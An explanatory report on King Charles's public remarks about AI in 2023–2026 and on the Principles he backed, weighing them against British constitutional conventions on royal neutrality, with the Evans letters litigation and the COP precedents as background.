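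Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the Principles but did not think they were enough. According to Thesis9, he told the BBC that companies could not keep acting as though they alone decided what happens. He pointed to recent cyber-attacks and to warnings that AI could soon undermine the encryption that protects online data. He also criticised governments for using incentives to attract AI companies while those companies warned about the dangers of their products.

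He objects that if AI can break the encryption that banks and hospitals rely on, people who have never used a company's products bear the risk of its decisions without having a say in them. Better principles would not change this as long as the companies apply the principles themselves.

Thesis9 argues that if a company endorses the Principles and then removes any route to a human appeal, or targets children with manipulative design, campaigners and regulators can more easily show that it broke its commitment. Companies can also adopt voluntary principles at once and apply them in every country where they operate, while legislation takes time and usually applies only in the jurisdiction that passed it.

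On the other hand, AI companies have made many similar pledges in recent years, and critics have consistently argued that these are no substitute for enforceable rules. Competition also makes such pledges hard to keep, whereas a law would bind every rival within a country. Pledges might also make legislation seem less urgent, though nobody has shown that these ones have done so.

The argument for quoting principles back at companies is persuasive when the wording is specific. For example, a journalist can find out whether a hospital's patients can appeal to a human. The argument is much weaker for "prudence at the frontier", because a company can nearly always claim to have been prudent. So public pressure is likely to work best on everyday harms and worst on the catastrophic dangers the King stressed in September.

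The Times called the Principles a "Machina Carta", after Magna Carta, the charter that English barons forced on King John in 1215. The comparison is flattering, because Magna Carta provided for a council of twenty-five barons to hold the king to its terms and the Principles have no equivalent. But Magna Carta lasted because later rulers reissued it and Parliament eventually made it law, and governments could likewise make some of the Principles law.

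Burnham was already pursuing binding rules by another route. On 30 November, four days before the reception, he told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" where AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. He warned of "significant harm" if developers and governments did not act quickly. ABC News quotes him as "drawing that line in the sand" and saying that humans "have to remain in control of this technology", a demand for control rather than the accountability called for in the Principles' headline.

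Burnham wants to use Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to negotiate a global agreement on AI. National leaders would ratify it at their summit in Manchester in November 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement could reach the most important AI companies. But the G20 cannot make law, so each government would have to pass and enforce its own rules. According to Thesis9's account of a Politico report, Burnham has said that waiting until the summit would be too slow.

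## What a British monarch may say about policy, and whether these statements keep to it

Conventions, rather than statute, limit which subjects a British monarch may discuss in public. Monarchs and ministers treat these practices as binding, although courts do not enforce them. In *R (Miller) v Secretary of State for Exiting the European Union* (2017), the Supreme Court described judges as "neither the parents nor the guardians" of political conventions. If the King demanded a ban on chatbots, nobody could sue him for it, but ministers would have to object, probably in private at first. If he persisted, the monarchy would lose public support over the dispute.

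### Advice, neutrality and the right to warn

In official matters the King follows ministers' advice because they, unlike him, answer to an elected Parliament. He must also stay neutral, but people disagree about how far that duty extends. The *Cabinet Manual* (2011), the government's guide to how it operates, states that the sovereign "does not become publicly involved in the party politics of government". Journalists often describe a stricter rule. The Next Web wrote before the Dumfries House meeting that the sovereign takes no position on contested questions. CNN, in a report copied in Your Democracy's *the king of england vs the next ruling intelligence* (2026), wrote that royals can draw attention to problems but "not necessarily suggest any ways to solve them".

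A king who backed a slowdown in AI development would break the rule as The Next Web describes it, but arguably not as the *Cabinet Manual* does. Whether companies should slow down is certainly a contested question, but in September 2026 the dispute was mostly between American executives rather than British parties.

In *The English Constitution* (1867), the journalist Walter Bagehot wrote that a monarch has three rights: to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. He imagined a king telling a minister that the decision was the minister's and that the Crown would support it, "but observe that I warn". According to Times Higher Education's *Speaking Volumes*, the future George V copied out these rights in 1894 while reading the book with a Cambridge professor, and Elizabeth II exercised them at her weekly audience with the prime minister.

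These rights apply to the King's dealings with ministers and depend on privacy, since a minister he had warned publicly could hardly claim his support afterwards. They therefore do not cover a public warning to AI companies. The royal official who told Politico that the King wanted to "encourage debate" used Bagehot's word, but Bagehot meant encouraging the monarch's own government. Whether Charles may warn Nvidia depends on neutrality and on what ministers will accept.

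What the King may say also depends on the kind of speech he is giving. Ministers write the King's Speech at the opening of Parliament, as phrases like "My Government will" in *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) show. In July 2024 a new Labour government had him announce that it would seek "the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful AI models. The speech he read in May 2026 contained no standalone AI bill, as Jones noted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (2026), but nobody took this as a change in the King's own views. In his Christmas broadcast, by contrast, he speaks without ministerial advice.

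Most of his other speeches fall in between. His staff usually draft them, and the Palace consults the government when they touch on policy or foreign relations. His remarks on AI at Bletchley, Dumfries House and Buckingham Palace were of this kind, so it is hard to tell how much of them is his own opinion. CNN reported that in 2024 he told Commonwealth leaders that AI should work "for our societies, not against them". He was speaking as Head of the Commonwealth, a role in which he does not formally act on British ministers' advice.

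### The letters to ministers

Charles was not neutral before his accession. As Prince of Wales, he wrote to ministers for decades about causes that interested him. In April 2005, shortly after the Freedom of Information Act came into force, the Guardian journalist Rob Evans asked government departments for some of these letters, written in 2004 and 2005. The law firm Bevan Brittan (2015) described what followed as a ten-year battle. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* reports that the departments first denied that the letters existed and then refused to release them. The Information Commissioner, who rules on such disputes, sided with the departments.

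Evans appealed, and the Upper Tribunal heard six days of evidence and argument. The departments relied on a convention that the heir to the throne should learn how government works in confidence. Two constitutional scholars disagreed about its scope. Rodney Brazier, the departments' witness, thought it could cover the Prince's own representations to ministers, while Adam Tomkins, for Evans, argued that it was narrower. On 18 September 2012 the tribunal ordered the release of 27 letters. It called them "advocacy correspondence" because the Prince was using them to promote causes, and it did not regard this as part of learning how government works.

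The departments did not appeal. Instead, the Attorney General, Dominic Grieve, issued a certificate on 16 October 2012 that overrode the tribunal, according to the UK Supreme Court's press summary. He argued that the letters could make the Prince appear to disagree with government policy. If the Prince lost his neutrality as heir, Grieve wrote, he "cannot easily recover it when he is King". The High Court found these reasons "cogent and not irrational", according to UKSC Blog's *Case Preview*, and accepted that the letters were part of the Prince's preparation for the throne. The Court of Appeal disagreed.

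In *R (Evans) v Attorney General*, decided on 26 March 2015, the Supreme Court ruled against Grieve's successor by five votes to two. The judges also struck down the veto over environmental information, by six to one, because it conflicted with European law (UKSC Blog, *New Judgment*, 2015). The leading judgment held that a minister could not override a court or tribunal merely because he disagreed with it. Policy Exchange's *Judging the Public Interest* (2015) criticised the ruling and proposed an act to restore the veto. The dispute was about who decides when the public may read a document, and the Supreme Court did not rule on whether the Prince should have written the letters.

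In May 2015, six days after a general election, the Cabinet Office published letters Charles had written to ministers as Prince of Wales. In one, he told Tony Blair that British forces in Iraq lacked the resources they needed, citing delays in replacing their helicopters. In another, he urged a badger cull to control tuberculosis in cattle. His public remarks on AI are milder and do not name a policy for ministers to adopt.

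Nobody outside government can check whether Charles has done so privately, for example by pressing Andy Burnham for an AI law. Since January 2011 the Freedom of Information Act has given an absolute exemption to communications with the monarch, the heir and the second in line. The exemption lasts for twenty years or until five years after the monarch's death, whichever is later. Evans succeeded only because he made his request before the change, when officials and judges still had to weigh the public interest.

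The Act applies only to public authorities, so it does not cover his letters to companies or the files of the charities that ran the Dumfries House meeting either. The separate regulations on environmental information contain no absolute exemption for the monarch, so a request for a letter to ministers about data centres' water use might succeed if a tribunal thought the public interest favoured release.

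This secrecy is reasonable, since Bagehot's right to warn would be useless if every warning were reported. But it also lets the King appear neutral whether or not he is neutral in private. His public statements are therefore weak evidence of how far he tries to influence AI policy.

### From campaigner to king

In a 2018 BBC documentary, Charles said that he would not continue his campaigning as King, adding, "I'm not that stupid". In his first address as King, on 9 September 2022, he said that he could no longer give so much time and energy to the issues he cared about. He was promising to do less, which leaves him some room to speak.

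The limits on the King's involvement in policy soon became an issue over climate change. In October 2022 The Sunday Times reported that Liz Truss, then prime minister, had objected to his attending COP27, the United Nations climate summit in Egypt. The Palace said that he had sought the government's advice and that both sides had agreed he would not go. Instead, he held a reception at Buckingham Palace two days before the summit opened. Rishi Sunak, who had replaced Truss, attended.

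A year later, with the agreement of Sunak's government, he spoke at the opening of COP28 in Dubai. He warned world leaders that humanity was carrying out a "vast, frightening experiment" on the planet and asked them practical questions about finance and institutions. Ten weeks earlier, Sunak had delayed a ban on new petrol cars, a decision that Labour opposed, but the King did not mention cars. He was still involved in 2026, and the Royal Family's website carries a message encouraging delegates at COP31 in Turkey.

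Charles was as passionate about the climate in 2022 as he was in 2023, but the prime minister's view of whether Charles's presence would help had changed. The precedents therefore suggest that a monarch can discuss a difficult subject in strong language if ministers are content and he avoids the details on which parties disagree. Charles also learned from them to phrase his suggestions as questions.

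### The four occasions compared

The King spoke at other people's events in 2023 and 2025 and at his own in 2026. At Bletchley he was helping with a government summit, as Elizabeth II had done with her video for the 2021 climate summit in Britain. When a government invites the King to speak, ministers share responsibility for what he says, but he bears more of it at his own event.

Ministers very probably knew what the King would say at Bletchley, because his wording closely matched theirs. The copy of the speech he later gave Huang contained nothing new for them to approve, but none of the reports of the handover establishes whether they knew about it beforehand. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, attended the September event, as did the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, according to Syzov's *Король Англії висловив свої сумніви щодо штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian report.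 Burnham himself attended the December event.

The Palace probably consulted the government about the September speech. It released extracts beforehand and published the speech on The Royal Family's website the same day, which would have been reckless without consultation because the King was addressing foreign companies about existential danger. Narayan's presence as a minister does not prove that the government had approved the text, since Narayan could in theory have been hearing it for the first time.

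British parties have disagreed about AI regulation more than about AI safety. Sunak said in 2023 that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", while Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. No major party argues against AI safety, and the King's general statements about managing risk stay within that agreement. He has not said publicly whether safety requires a law.

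The King came closest to making a specific request in December, when he called for "more rapid and practical implementation" of the Principles. The Principles are voluntary, so he was not asking Parliament to legislate. But their practical implications include a warning about data centres built without local people's involvement, and ministers had been trying since 2025 to get data centres built faster. Someone opposing a planning application for a data centre could quote a text the King had urged people to implement. The connection is remote, and he did not mention planning, but no passage reporters quoted from the Bletchley message came as close to a current domestic dispute.

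Relations with Washington are more delicate. The United States supported the Bletchley summit, but by September 2026 Donald Trump had rejected constraints on the AI industry, and The Next Web reported that the United States was asking the G20 not to set up any system for governing AI. At Dumfries House the King called for "international cooperation and consensus", and the Palace had said that China would be represented, without giving details. He did not criticise any government, but an American official could reasonably have concluded that he preferred the British approach.

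A monarch does not break the rules merely by disagreeing with another government. In May 2025, while Trump was talking about annexing Canada, Charles opened its parliament as King of Canada and called the country "strong and free" in his speech. Canadian ministers had advised him to go and had written most of what he said about policy. Burnham wanted a global agreement on AI, so the King's general call for cooperation matched his prime minister's policy.

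### Whether he went too far

News reports of the September meeting and the December reception included little constitutional criticism of the King's role. Most of the objections they covered were to AI itself or to voluntary rules. Before the September meeting, for example, campaigners wrote "AI? Eh naw" in huge letters on Prestwick beach (Geo News, *King Charles faces bold AI backlash*, 2026). The Next Web made an argument more awkward for the Palace, that nobody outside the room could tell whether the event was convening or lobbying.

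A critic could say that the King had promoted a solution as well as pointing out a problem. Before the meeting, a royal source told The Sunday Times, as quoted by The News International, that he wanted to ask, "Would it be helpful to have a set of principles?" The source added that the King did not think it would be easy but felt that "doesn't mean we shouldn't try". Eleven weeks later he hosted the launch of a set of principles and urged people to carry them out faster. His question was neutral only if he had no preferred answer, and his later promotion of the principles is hard to defend under CNN's account of what royals may do.

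He also called AI's pace "deeply concerning" while the industry was arguing about that pace. He did not endorse anyone's plan, but his concern was more useful to the executives who wanted a slowdown than to Huang.

The companies also gained, because their executives spent a day in private with a minister who makes AI policy, at the invitation of the head of state. The public has no record of what they asked for. Britain's AI establishment was already close to the industry. That month Matt Clifford, who had written the government's plan for exploiting AI, left the chair of a state research agency after taking a job at Anthropic. Bloomberg's *King Charles Meets CEOs in Bid to Promote US-UK Investment* (2026) reports that the King met executives from some of the same firms, OpenAI and Google, in New York in April. Promoting investment on a state visit is ordinary royal work, but it makes it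 hard to call his relationship with these companies neutral.

The King avoids trouble by speaking vaguely, but this also lets others claim his support. Trump told The Telegraph in spring 2026 that the King "would have taken a very different stand" from the British government on the war against Iran. Fortune (2026) replied that the King aligns with the government of the day on policy. Huang did much the same as Trump, in a friendlier way, when he traced his own "responsible optimism" to the King.

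His defenders can answer much of this. He stayed at Dumfries House for only 20 minutes, according to CNN, so he was not there to steer the private talks. He asked for no law, and anyone could ignore his advice without penalty. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press that Britain has "an independence of spirit" and that coming to Buckingham Palace has a certain cachet. If rivals will talk only in that setting, the meeting has some public value even if the companies also benefit. Burnham's warning to Parliament four days before the December reception was at least as strong as the King's remarks at the reception, so they could hardly have embarrassed his government.

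The defence based on ministers' agreement is persuasive, but a king who speaks strongly only when the prime minister agrees with him lends the prime minister his prestige, and he would appear to oppose any opposition party that wanted lighter rules. That conflict has not arisen over AI, because the parties have not divided over the points he raised. By the *Cabinet Manual*'s wording, he kept out of party politics on all four occasions. His judgement of AI's pace in September and his support for the Principles in December are harder to reconcile with the stricter standards that journalists apply.

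The Principles are the larger risk for the King, because he has told the country that there is "little time to lose" in implementing them. If Burnham's government put them into a bill and the opposition voted against it, he could not easily withdraw that statement, and he would then have to read out the government's plans for the bill at the next opening of Parliament.
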